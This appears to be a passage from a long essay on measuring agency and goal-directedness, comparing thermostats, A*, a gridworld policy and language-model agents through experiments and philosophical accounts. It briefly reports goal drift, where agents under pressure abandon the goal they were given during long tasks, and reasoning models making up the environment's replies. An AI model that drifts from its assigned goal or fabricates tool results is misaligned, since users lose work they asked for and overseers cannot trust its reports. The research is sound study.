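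All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have superseded them. The experiment also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to agents in use now, though the method applies to any model.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. If it is equally careless on both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. A low score could also arise because developers train models to be brief and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be putting brevity ahead of the tower.

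The score can't rank the four test systems by agency. A thermostat always does what it can to keep the room at the set point, A* always completes its search, and the gridworld policy always follows its table. All three fully use the abilities they have, so each would score 1, above GPT-4o. Capability-adjusted goal-directedness is useful for comparing systems that can perform below their ability.

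### A language model in a gridworld

Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in almost the same situation as the gridworld policy. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

Every step was optimal in open grids, compared with 67% of steps in the densest mazes. On average, 97% of steps were optimal on the 7-by-7 grids and 79% on the 15-by-15 grids.

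The researchers then rotated the grids by 90 degrees, reflected them, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. The frozen gridworld policy would fail most such tests because, unlike the language model and A*, it does not receive the new map as input. The language model is no better than A* at this task, since A* would have been right at every step.

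In another set of runs, a locked door blocked the way and the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the useless key in 17% of them. Of its suboptimal steps, 75% led toward the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest the model learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. The key could then have competed with the goal in the prompt. An observer who assumed the model wanted only to reach the goal would predict most of its steps but miss this pattern in its mistakes.

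They also looked for a map inside the network. A probe, itself a small neural network, correctly identified about 70% of the squares as wall, open floor, goal or the model's own position. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids, but walls were harder to recover.

The decoded map might explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the decoded one. But in an open grid a random step is often right too, since two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal. The model's steps also fit the real grid slightly better, with 87% optimal on the real grid and 83% on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues think this is because their decoded map reduced a blurred position to a single square.

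The researchers could also decode the model's plans. After the model had reasoned but before it moved, a decoder identified its next step 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the model's internal states from before it reasoned, the decoder identified the next step only 42% of the time, but it got the first five steps all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to shift the model's internal states from the general route toward the next step.

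Decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief: the model should use it, and it should be accurate, fit with other beliefs and occur across different domains. Arghal and colleagues altered the internal numbers to move the goal or the model's own position. This affected the model's choice of action only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model read the map or just before it output the action. Altering single layers at the places where they had decoded the map had no effect. The evidence that the model uses the information is therefore weaker than for the Sokoban network, where changing the stored plan usually changed the route.

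GPT-OSS-20B did much worse when fog hid part of the grid. It retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. Both tended to reason about the next step from their current position and ignore their earlier moves, although the researchers had given them the full history.

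### Goal drift

A thermostat set to 68 stays at 68 until someone turns the dial. A language-model agent's goal, however, is a passage in a text that keeps growing. An instruction of 100 tokens makes up a tenth of the text after 1,000 tokens and a thousandth after 100,000. The model doesn't give all text equal weight, but more and more text besides the instruction can influence what it does. This may lead to goal drift, a gradual departure from the original goal over a long task.

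Chatbots showed something similar in long conversations. The Gradient's *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots* describes how a model follows instructions reasonably well in a new chat window but may stop playing its role after several rounds. To measure this, its author and some collaborators built a system that generates test conversations of any length.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave each agent a goal and then exposed it to pressure toward competing goals. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift tended to increase as agents became more likely to continue patterns from earlier in the text. One would expect this if the text predictor still influences the agent, because after a hundred similar actions,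 another one is a likely continuation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the result doesn't show how long a current agent keeps its goal.

An agent that strays from its goal after three hours may have drifted, or it may have reached a step it can't do. To find out, an experimenter could give a fresh copy of the agent the same situation and the original goal, without the long history. If the fresh copy continues correctly, the first agent had the ability and the long history was the problem. If the fresh copy also fails, the first agent's failure is not evidence of drift.

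Keeping a goal for a long time can't be enough for a high degree of agency, or thermostats would have more agency than most people. Goal drift matters more in a system that can pursue many different goals, because if a user can give it a new goal through text, other text can also displace that goal.

### Why task length measures ability as well as agency

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then found how long a task takes people when an agent succeeds at it half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this was about 50 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newer agents can complete far longer tasks.

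The 50 minutes is the time a person would need for such a task, which an agent might finish in five. Conversely, a thermostat can run for twenty years without help, but nothing it does would take a person long.

An agent can finish longer tasks without becoming more persistent or planning further ahead, just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. A better-trained version that gets each step right with probability 0.995 has about the same chance of finishing a 138-step task.

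The length of the tasks an agent can complete doesn't show whether it fails because it lacks skill or because it abandons its goal. An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step would finish about half of its 69-step tasks, and so would an agent that never made a mistake but had a 1% chance of abandoning its goal at each step.

Some long tasks need hardly any of the abilities that people associate with agency. Finding the shortest route across a map with a million junctions would take a person weeks, but A* can do it in one search. Finishing a long software project is better evidence of agency, because an agent that never noticed and corrected its own mistakes would rarely manage it. Recovering from mistakes is part of steering toward a goal, so task length does measure agency to some extent.

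Everitt and colleagues' method suggests how to separate the two. Suppose an agent completes each of 20 steps correctly 99% of the time when given them one at a time. If its mistakes are independent, it should complete the whole task 82% of the time. If it does so only 41% of the time, and random behaviour never succeeds, it is achieving half of what its abilities would allow. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes could do better than 82%, which would show that testing the steps separately had missed one of its abilities.

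## Accounts on which agency starts at a threshold

Several philosophers and scientists set conditions that a system must meet to be an agent at all. If they are right, some of the four systems have no agency. MEG can put a thermostat and a language-model agent on the same scale, but that scale measures agency only if both have some.

### Systems that maintain themselves

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from the idea, common to earlier definitions, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this shared idea.

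Barandiaran and his co-authors argue that an agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer can call a table, a pen and a lamp one "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them a unit. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would be another agent in need of an observer, and so on without end. This regress shows that some agents must draw their own boundaries, but not that all must.

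Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde also require an agent to be the source of its activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. Rosenblueth and his colleagues had counted behaviour as active if the object supplied the energy, but a gliding bird is active even though the wind supplies the energy, because it steers with slight movements. Statistics on how a system and its environment influence each other don't settle the matter either, because a diver and someone who has slipped off a cliff fall in almost the same way. The diver differs in having started the fall by jumping, and an agent must at least sometimes change the conditions under which it interacts with its environment.

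The third condition is normativity, which requires an agent to act according to its own norms. Its actions can fail by a standard that its own organisation sets, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of motion. Parkinson's tremors don't meet this condition because they serve none of the patient's goals, even though they come from the patient's body. A system must have all three properties at once to be an agent. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth is good for it, but the cat is the one acting.

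Barandiaran and colleagues treat a bacterium swimming toward sugar as a clear case of an agent because it meets their conditions. Its chemical reactions separate it from its surroundings by building the membrane around them and replacing their own ingredients. Those reactions stop without food, so sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. The bacterium also changes how it turns its flagella in response to the sugar it detects.

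They don't discuss thermostats, but a household thermostat fails two of the conditions. It may be a source of activity, since it changes how much heat enters the room. But a factory made its parts, which would last for years in a drawer without maintaining one another. The standard of 68 degrees comes from whoever turned the dial, and only the people in the room suffer if the temperature falls to 50.

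The verdict is less obvious if the thermostat's switch runs on a battery that fails in the cold, and the heater it controls keeps that battery warm. Each process then depends on another to keep going, which is close to how Barandiaran and his co-authors define a self-sustaining network. They could answer that an agent has to regulate itself as a whole, without a separate controller that follows a fixed standard. This excludes the thermostat, but it also makes reflexes puzzling, because a reflex can protect an animal while working independently of the rest of its body. They list reflexes among their unsolved problems.

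They also advise against treating a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed, which rules out A* and the gridworld policy.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They conclude that the models do not meet the individuality condition, because people build and maintain them and the models' own activity does nothing to keep them in existence. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, since the hardware does not depend on what it processes. The models do not meet the normativity condition either, because their goals come from the developers' training objectives and answering badly does not put them at risk of breaking down.

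A language model partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. A prompt sets the model going, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to something rolling downhill. But each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so it can partly reshape the slope. Memory, tools and written plans strengthen this effect, so a language-model agent comes closer to meeting the condition than a bare language model does, though it still fails the other two conditions.

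Barandiaran and Almendros support their conclusion partly by observing that a model can identify its earlier mistakes only if someone asks. This is no longer true of reasoning models, which, as they also describe, developers now build with self-evaluation and which can correct a step without a user's request. Barandiaran and Almendros could still reply that the standard for a correct step came from training. Better performance alone wouldn't change their conclusion, because their conditions for agency concern how a system is organised.

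"Transforming Agency" calls a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". An automaton carries out operations without human help, but people define the purpose of those operations. Summarising an article is an action when a person does it and an operation when a model does. The model's output still has the structure of purposeful behaviour, because people wrote its training texts for their own purposes, and further training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable.

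Barandiaran and colleagues consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, so they deny that these conditions are biased toward living things. The self-sustaining network could consist of habits instead of chemical reactions. Barandiaran and Almendros give themselves as an example. They identify as philosophers, and by struggling to get a sentence right they maintain the interests and plans that make up that identity. A robot could in principle have habits that sustain each other in a similar way.

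The reply shows that machines could count as agents under the definition, but it doesn't explain why a goal must be the system's own. A chess program beats its opponent whether the goal of checkmate came from its own organisation or from a programmer. Barandiaran and his co-authors would say that the program wins only by our standards and has nothing at stake. That matters if we are asking whether anything is good or bad for the program, but much less if we are asking whether it can steer a game toward checkmate.

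### Behaviour that learning explains

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought agency required a history of learning, not self-maintenance. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), he argued that an agent must both think and act, and that "The thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer 2007, *Normativity without Artifice*). He counted behaviour as action only if the meaning of an inner state helps to explain what that state causes. In the same way, a shout of "fire" could empty a theatre because of what it means, whereas it could start an avalanche because it is loud.

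Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions behind this idea:

1. An inner state of the system is correlated with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and finds they taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would not have reliably brought food, and the bird would not have formed the habit. The state therefore causes pecking because of what it indicates.

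A thermostat meets the first condition, since its inner state varies with the temperature. But an engineer connected that state to the heater, and the thermostat learned nothing. Dretske made much the same point about the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Botanists say it does this "in order to" attract pollinators, but he pointed out that it would change colour whether or not any pollinators came.

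The trained gridworld policy seems to pass. Its input indicates which cell it is in, and it learned during training to step east from some cells and north from others. If the experimenter had shuffled the cell labels before every step, training could not have produced a table that leads to the exit, so the policy's inputs cause its steps partly because they indicate where it is.

Butlin thinks these conditions are too weak, because AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets them. It develops an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas and learns to output "panda" when that pattern occurs. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. During training it receives the right answer for each picture, and its output doesn't affect which picture comes next.

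He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to how an output helps to bring about later success. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how this can happen. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the program corrects each error completely. In the gridworld, the last step before the exit gets an estimate of −1 + 10 = 9. When the program next takes the step before that one, its estimate becomes −1 + 9 = 8, although the step itself only lost a point. The program comes to prefer that step because of where it leads.

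On Butlin's account, A* isn't an agent because it plans without having learned anything. A language model trained only to predict text isn't one either, because its predictions in training don't affect the text that comes next. Butlin allows that a different kind of training could change this, if the model's outputs affected its later inputs and the whole sequence was evaluated. A language-model agent trained with rewards for finishing whole tasks meets both requirements.

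On Butlin's account, the frozen gridworld policy remains an agent because actions are defined by how they came about. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because the policy no longer adapts. Butlin's account also implies that two systems can make identical moves when only one of them is an agent. A second network trained to copy the policy's moves from a list of correct answers isn't an agent, even if it makes the same move in every cell. Neither is the gridworld table that someone filled in by rolling dice.

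Dennett asked why learning should count towards agency when evolution and design don't. Butlin suggests that a system that learns has some independence from what its designers knew. For example, a programmer can train a gridworld policy without knowing the way to the exit. Another answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, but this places the threshold where our intuitions already were, and Butlin calls it unsatisfying.

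Independence from the designer is a real difference, but it concerns where a capacity came from. Suppose two thermostats behave identically, each keeping a room at 68 degrees. An engineer wired one, while the other learned by trial and error which command warms a room and then had its settings frozen by the manufacturer. Dretske's conditions make only the second an agent. Butlin would defend the distinction by comparing it to biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood because of the history that produced hearts, and he thinks a history of learning can likewise make something a system's goal. If so, the second thermostat has a goal that the first lacks, but it is no better at controlling the temperature.

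### What is up to an agent

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) distinguishes agents from other systems that interact with their surroundings by whether anything they do is up to them. For example, it can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. In the paper's model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its accessible history (what this individual has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with things) and its environment. Its actions and goals also change these three factors. A cat that gets its owner's attention by pushing a glass off the table has learned something that may affect what it does tomorrow.

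The thermostat stores only whether the heater is on, and A* starts each search from scratch. The gridworld policy learned from experience in training, but nothing that happens to it now affects its later moves. So all three appear to fall below the threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. They suggest that one way to build an artificial agent might be to combine the design of simulated characters that store and draw on their experiences with that of Coscientist, a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. A language-model agent that keeps records of earlier tasks is a step in that direction.

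They count a model's tendency to make up answers as one sign that it isn't an agent. This is weak evidence, since people also misremember things and confidently fill the gaps.

Unlike Barandiaran and his co-authors, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't count single-celled organisms as agents. A cell regulates itself, but they think its reaction to light depends on what kind of cell it is, not on what that individual cell has learned. They don't require life or consciousness, so that their model doesn't rule out artificial agents from the start.

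One argument for a threshold is that people treat agents differently from other things. We rely on machines but trust people, and we would give a language model much more responsibility if it were an agent like us. But trust can grow by degrees, as it does with a learner driver. Even a yes-or-no decision may depend on a continuous quantity. For example, many countries let people vote at 18, although political judgement develops gradually.

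Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also take humans and higher animals as their model agents, so their definition predictably includes these and excludes thermostats. But any definition has to start from some clear cases, and theirs can still classify other cases in unexpected ways. Its requirement of an individual history excludes bacteria, which many biologists would count as agents, and could one day admit a machine.

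### Systems that change their own rules

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) look for something measurable. They sort systems by how an input I becomes an output R.

- In Class I, R = αI plus noise. The system has no memory, and its gain α may change over time but never because of the input.
- In Class II, R = T[I] plus noise. The transformation T can reshape the input and draw on memory, but the rule itself stays the same.
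- In Class III, the rule changes with the system's own activity: T at the next step = G(T now, R now), where G is the rule for updating T.

They propose that every agent must belong to Class III, though belonging to it isn't enough to make something an agent.

They classify thermostats inconsistently, listing "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, even though a bang-bang controller is one that switches fully on or off. In the thermostat they simulate, a regular square wave turns the gain up and down regardless of the input, so the device behaves more like a timer than a thermostat.

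By Kagan and colleagues' own definitions, a household thermostat belongs in Class II, because its one bit of memory affects its output. They use this kind of dependence on the past, called hysteresis, as their sign of memory in other devices. The thermostat's output also isn't just a multiple of its input, because no one can work out the temperature from the command "on". Misclassifying the thermostat doesn't affect their main conclusion, since it falls short of Class III either way.

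But Class III is easy to reach. A thermostat that swaps its commands when "on" cools the room would qualify, because its rule changes with the results of its own activity. Kagan and colleagues' own simulated example is a single electronic component that gradually adjusts its sensitivity, much as biological receptors do. They could fairly reply that they have offered only a necessary condition, but that leaves most of the task of separating agents from other systems undone.

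It can also be hard to tell a changed rule from a changed memory. Under this classification, recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, belong to Class III. But once training ends, such a network's parameters are fixed and only its memory changes, which seems to fit Class II. A language-model agent raises the same problem, since a note in its prompt could count as a new rule or as a new input to the old one.

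Kagan and colleagues argue that most people wouldn't want to call a thermostat an agent, so they can seem, like Dretske, to be protecting an intuition. Their best reply is that their test doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions. They feed a device a varying signal and track how strongly it responds over time. The thermostat's response stayed constant, while the self-adjusting component's drifted. The same test could put an unfamiliar system in Class III, whatever it is made of and however little it looks like an agent.

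### Degrees above the threshold

Which systems count as agents depends on the condition used. Some of the verdicts below come from the sources, while others come from applying the sources' conditions to systems they don't discuss.

| System | Maintains itself | Learned its behaviour (Dretske) | Learned from later effects (Butlin) | Continues to build on its own history | Changes its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
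| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| A* | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frozen gridworld policy | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bare language model | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Language-model agent | No | Yes | Yes, if trained on whole tasks | Not yet, but closer with memory | Depends on what counts as its rule |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | No | No | Probably |

If the threshold for agency is self-maintenance, a bacterium qualifies and a frozen gridworld policy doesn't, while a threshold of having learned gives the opposite result. Self-maintenance and learning therefore can't both be the single threshold for agency, though each could be the threshold for something else, such as having interests or having learned to pursue a goal.

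An account can set a threshold for agency and still allow degrees above it. Barandiaran and his co-authors say that normativity can be stronger or weaker, and that agency expands as a system deals with more of space and time. For example, a bacterium detects only whether sugar is increasing or decreasing. Honey bees, according to one proposal, find their way back to the hive by matching a remembered sequence of views, and people can also represent places and times in symbols. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces a similar progression from the self-maintenance of protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy. None of the four test systems has a place on this scale, so it can't be used to compare the agency of A* with that of a thermostat.

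Dennett would object that nature has no such line, and that the systems on either side differ only slightly. But a small difference can sometimes have a large effect. Suppose a chemical network contains 1,000 molecules of a substance that it needs to make more of itself. If each molecule produces an average of 0.9 replacements before it breaks down, about 350 are left after ten rounds, and the network is dying out. If each produces an average of 1.1, there are about 2,600 after ten rounds. The line between networks that sustain themselves and those that don't is at exactly 1, and its position doesn't depend on an observer.

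Butlin accepts that a system trained by reinforcement learning becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, so on his account agency comes in degrees even when a system is only starting to become an agent. Before training, the gridworld policy moves at random. After a few runs it may have learned only the last step before the exit, and later it can find its way from every cell.

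## The objection that agency depends on the observer

All the measures of agency so far require someone to make choices first. MEG depends on which variables the observer measures, optimisation power depends on the choice of baseline, and Kenton and colleagues' test depends on which variables count as mechanisms. Some researchers conclude that agency depends partly, or entirely, on the observer.

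This objection can mean at least three things. Agency may be relative, so that whether a thermostat has it depends on the observer's choices. It may be trivial, so that every system has it. Or the concept may be incoherent, so that it makes no sense to ask how much agency a system has.

An argument for one of these charges may not support the others. Whether a lamp is to the left of a chair depends on where the observer stands, but the question has an answer once we know the observer's position, and not everything is to the left of everything else. Every physical object has a temperature, but a boiling kettle is hotter than an ice cube. Similarly, agency could come in degrees even if every system had some. A critic who claims that degrees are meaningless would have to show that every system has the same amount.

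### Four choices about a thermostat

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency is relative to a reference frame. The paper adapts Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. An observer must make a choice before judging each condition, and the four choices together form the reference frame.

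The observer first has to draw a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. For a thermostat, the boundary could enclose only the sensor and switch, or the heater as well. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The boundary of a learning program could enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Jiang (2019) that the choice of boundary can change which policy is optimal.

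The choice of boundary can also change the score. Suppose a thermostat always gives the right command when the room is too hot or too cold, but a faulty relay does the opposite one time in twenty. If the boundary encloses only the thermostat, the output is the command, and the MEG is the maximum of 0.69 nats per decision. If the boundary also encloses the relay and heater, the output is heat or no heat, which is right 95% of the time, and the score falls to 0.49.

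These scores don't conflict, because they belong to different objects. A person weighs more with a coat on, but we don't conclude from this that weight depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of boundary may seem different from the other choices, since it determines which system is being discussed, and their argument doesn't rely on it alone.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues, whose method identifies different agents depending on which variables a causal model includes. An observer who records the room temperature, the position of the thermostat's switch and the heater's output might conclude that the switch causes the heating. An energy company that records only the outdoor temperature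 and each home's gas use will have no thermostat in its model and will conclude that cold weather causes the heating.

But these models aren't equally good. If someone cuts the wire between the switch and the heater, the company's model will wrongly predict that gas use rises on the next cold night. We have good reason to prefer variables that still give correct predictions when someone interferes with the system, although Abel and colleagues call the choice of variables arbitrary.

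Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of a goal with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees Celsius. An observer could say that this is its goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To decide which of these goals are meaningful, the observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or Dennett's test of whether talk of goals is useful.

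The remaining choice is what counts as adaptation. A thermostat adapts if any change in output counts, since its command changes with the temperature, but not if the rule itself has to change, since it follows the same rule all winter. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. This suggests that people who disagree about whether a thermostat adapts can settle the dispute by specifying what it adapts to. They can agree that it adapts to a cold room but not to a heater that has started cooling.

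Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a formal definition of reference frames, and a proof that agency depends on them, for later work. They infer that agency is frame-dependent because each of its conditions is. This step in particular needs a proof, because a combination of frame-dependent conditions can have the same truth value in every frame. For example, "the lamp is left of the chair" and "the chair is left of the lamp" each depend on where the observer stands, but they are never both true. Similarly, a rock might fail to adapt in every frame in which it is the source of its movements. It would then lack agency in every frame.

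The argument does hold for the thermostat, however. An observer can draw the boundary around the device, include its switch among the variables, find it useful to treat a warm room as its goal, and count any change in output as adaptation. The thermostat then meets all four conditions. If the observer changes only the standard of adaptation, to a stricter one, the thermostat no longer meets all four.

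### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004) had developed a similar idea more exactly in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*. They define an observable as a variable together with a statement of its possible values and the feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite set of observables. For example, a wine taster might use colour, acidity and sweetness, while a buyer might use maker, vintage and price.

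In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described. At a given level, they look for three features: interactivity (the system changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

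A thermostat with a hidden clock shows how much the level can matter. Suppose the clock lowers the set point from 68 to 60 at eleven at night and raises it again at six in the morning. An observer who records only the room temperature and whether the heater is on finds all three features. The device is interactive because it responds to the temperature, autonomous because it turns the heater on at six although the temperature has stayed at 63, and adaptable because it follows a different rule overnight than during the day. A second observer, who also records the time of day, finds one fixed rule for temperature and time together. At this level the device is still interactive, but it is not autonomous or adaptable.

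The thermostat therefore stops being an agent when the observer learns more about it. If the most detailed level always gave the right answer, people might stop being agents too, since an observer who recorded every event in a brain might find that nothing changes without a stimulus. Floridi and Sanders instead argue that the right level depends on the purpose, as it does with the wine.

However, views from different levels can be related to each other, so they aren't just rival opinions. Floridi and Sanders imagine a chess game seen from an angle that shows each piece's column but not its row. A rook moving along its column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. Someone who saw only the rows would be equally puzzled, but together the two observers could reconstruct the game. The two views of the thermostat are related in a similar way, because the second observer can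 explain everything the first one saw, including why the heater came on at six.

Floridi and Sanders' method supports the charge that agency is relative, but not the other two charges. Once an observer has listed the observables, anyone can check whether a device has the three features, and many devices will lack them.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

The charge that every system trivially has agency rests mainly on results about goals. The simplest uses a reward function that gives zero for everything. Abel and colleagues trace this case to work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng. With this function, every policy earns the highest possible total, zero, so a thermostat, a thermostat with reversed contacts and a coin are all optimal. If having a goal only meant behaving optimally for some reward function, everything would have a goal.

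But this goal doesn't help predict what the thermostat will do. An observer who assumes that the thermostat values every outcome equally has no reason to expect one command rather than the other, so the thermostat's MEG with respect to this goal is zero.

McGregor and colleagues proved that every system can be described as acting optimally towards some goal, given some beliefs, though the description may be trivial. They suppose that a theorist knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist then looks for an imagined environment, with a condition for success, in which that behaviour gives the best chance of succeeding. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes, and the success condition represents its goal.

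A description of this kind can make a system's behaviour uniquely optimal if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. Suppose a device tosses a coin to decide whether to turn on a heater. If turning it on would succeed with probability 0.8 and leaving it off with probability 0.6, tossing the coin succeeds with probability 0.7, so always turning it on would be better. The coin toss can be optimal only if both options are equally good, and then always turning the heater on is optimal too.

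Being uniquely specified by a goal is not a sign of agency, because a thermostat stuck in the "on" position has this property and a language-model agent that samples its words at random does not.

Limited memory can change this. McGregor and colleagues discuss the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple version, a driver has to go straight on at one junction and turn off at the next, but the junctions look identical and the driver can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. A driver who turns off with probability p at each junction succeeds with probability (1 − p)p, which is highest when p is one half. The single best policy for a driver without memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each junction, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

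Requiring a system's beliefs to change sensibly as it receives new information doesn't exclude trivial descriptions if the system's memory is unlimited. McGregor and colleagues prove that if such a system's behaviour is optimal for some attributed beliefs, it will still be optimal after the theorist updates those beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule. The theorist has to assume in the update that the system hasn't yet succeeded, because a system that only needs to succeed once has nothing left to gain afterwards.

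In a technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether the method of Orseau and colleagues can distinguish agents from other systems, even in principle. Their results defeat any definition that requires only that some goal fit a system's behaviour, but are less of a problem for a method that weights goals by length. McGregor and colleagues also accept that some descriptions are more useful than others, and that their framework can't yet identify which. They suspect that the answer depends on limits on memory and other resources.

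### A goal or its opposite

A person who misses a train may have wanted to catch it and misjudged the time, or may not have wanted to catch it at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide the explanation of a policy π into a reward function R, which represents what the system wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour:

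p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. One example is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. A thermostat's behavior therefore has many possible explanations, including these four.

| What the thermostat wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| A room close to 68 degrees | It picks the best command |
| A room far from 68 degrees | It picks the worst command |
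| Nothing | It follows its rule regardless |
| To give exactly the commands its rule gives | It picks the best command |

All four predict the same command in every situation, so observing the thermostat for longer won't help us choose between them. Testing it in new environments won't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy.

The first explanation can't be much simpler than the last two. Any explanation that predicts a policy exactly contains enough information to reconstruct it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. If that description takes 1,000 bits, adding a few more bits produces either of the last two explanations, so both are close to the minimum. Turning the first explanation into the second only requires two minus signs, one for the want and one for the choice.

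Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases would be longer than these trivial ones, because it would have to specify details such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their proofs about simplicity assume a programming language that can express operations such as "pick the best" in a short program.

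Their result makes it hard to know what a system wants, but it is less of a problem for measuring how goal-directed the system is. MEG gives the thermostat the same score under either of the first two explanations. The third explanation is a bigger problem, because a thermostat that wants nothing isn't goal-directed at all. MEG excludes that explanation by assuming that behaviour depends to some degree on the utility of the available actions.

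Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because nobody can derive them from observation alone. They infer that people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. A measurement of agency is therefore relative to some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. But an observer who fixes one such assumption can still get different scores for different systems, so it doesn't follow that every system is equally goal-directed.

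### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard come closest to calling the concept incoherent. They give three examples in which, they argue, a behavioural measure can't distinguish a system with a goal from one that moves at random.

1. A mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any.
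2. A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is as good as any behaviour open to it.
3. A black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so again random movement is optimal.

If being optimal for a goal were enough, the mice and the stone would all be goal-directed. But MEG also requires the goal to predict behaviour better than chance, and in each example every available move has the same value Q. The predicted probability of each of n moves is then 1/n, whatever the value of β, and the score is

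ln(1/n) − ln(1/n) = 0.

The stone has only one option, so n is 1 and even the maximum score is zero.

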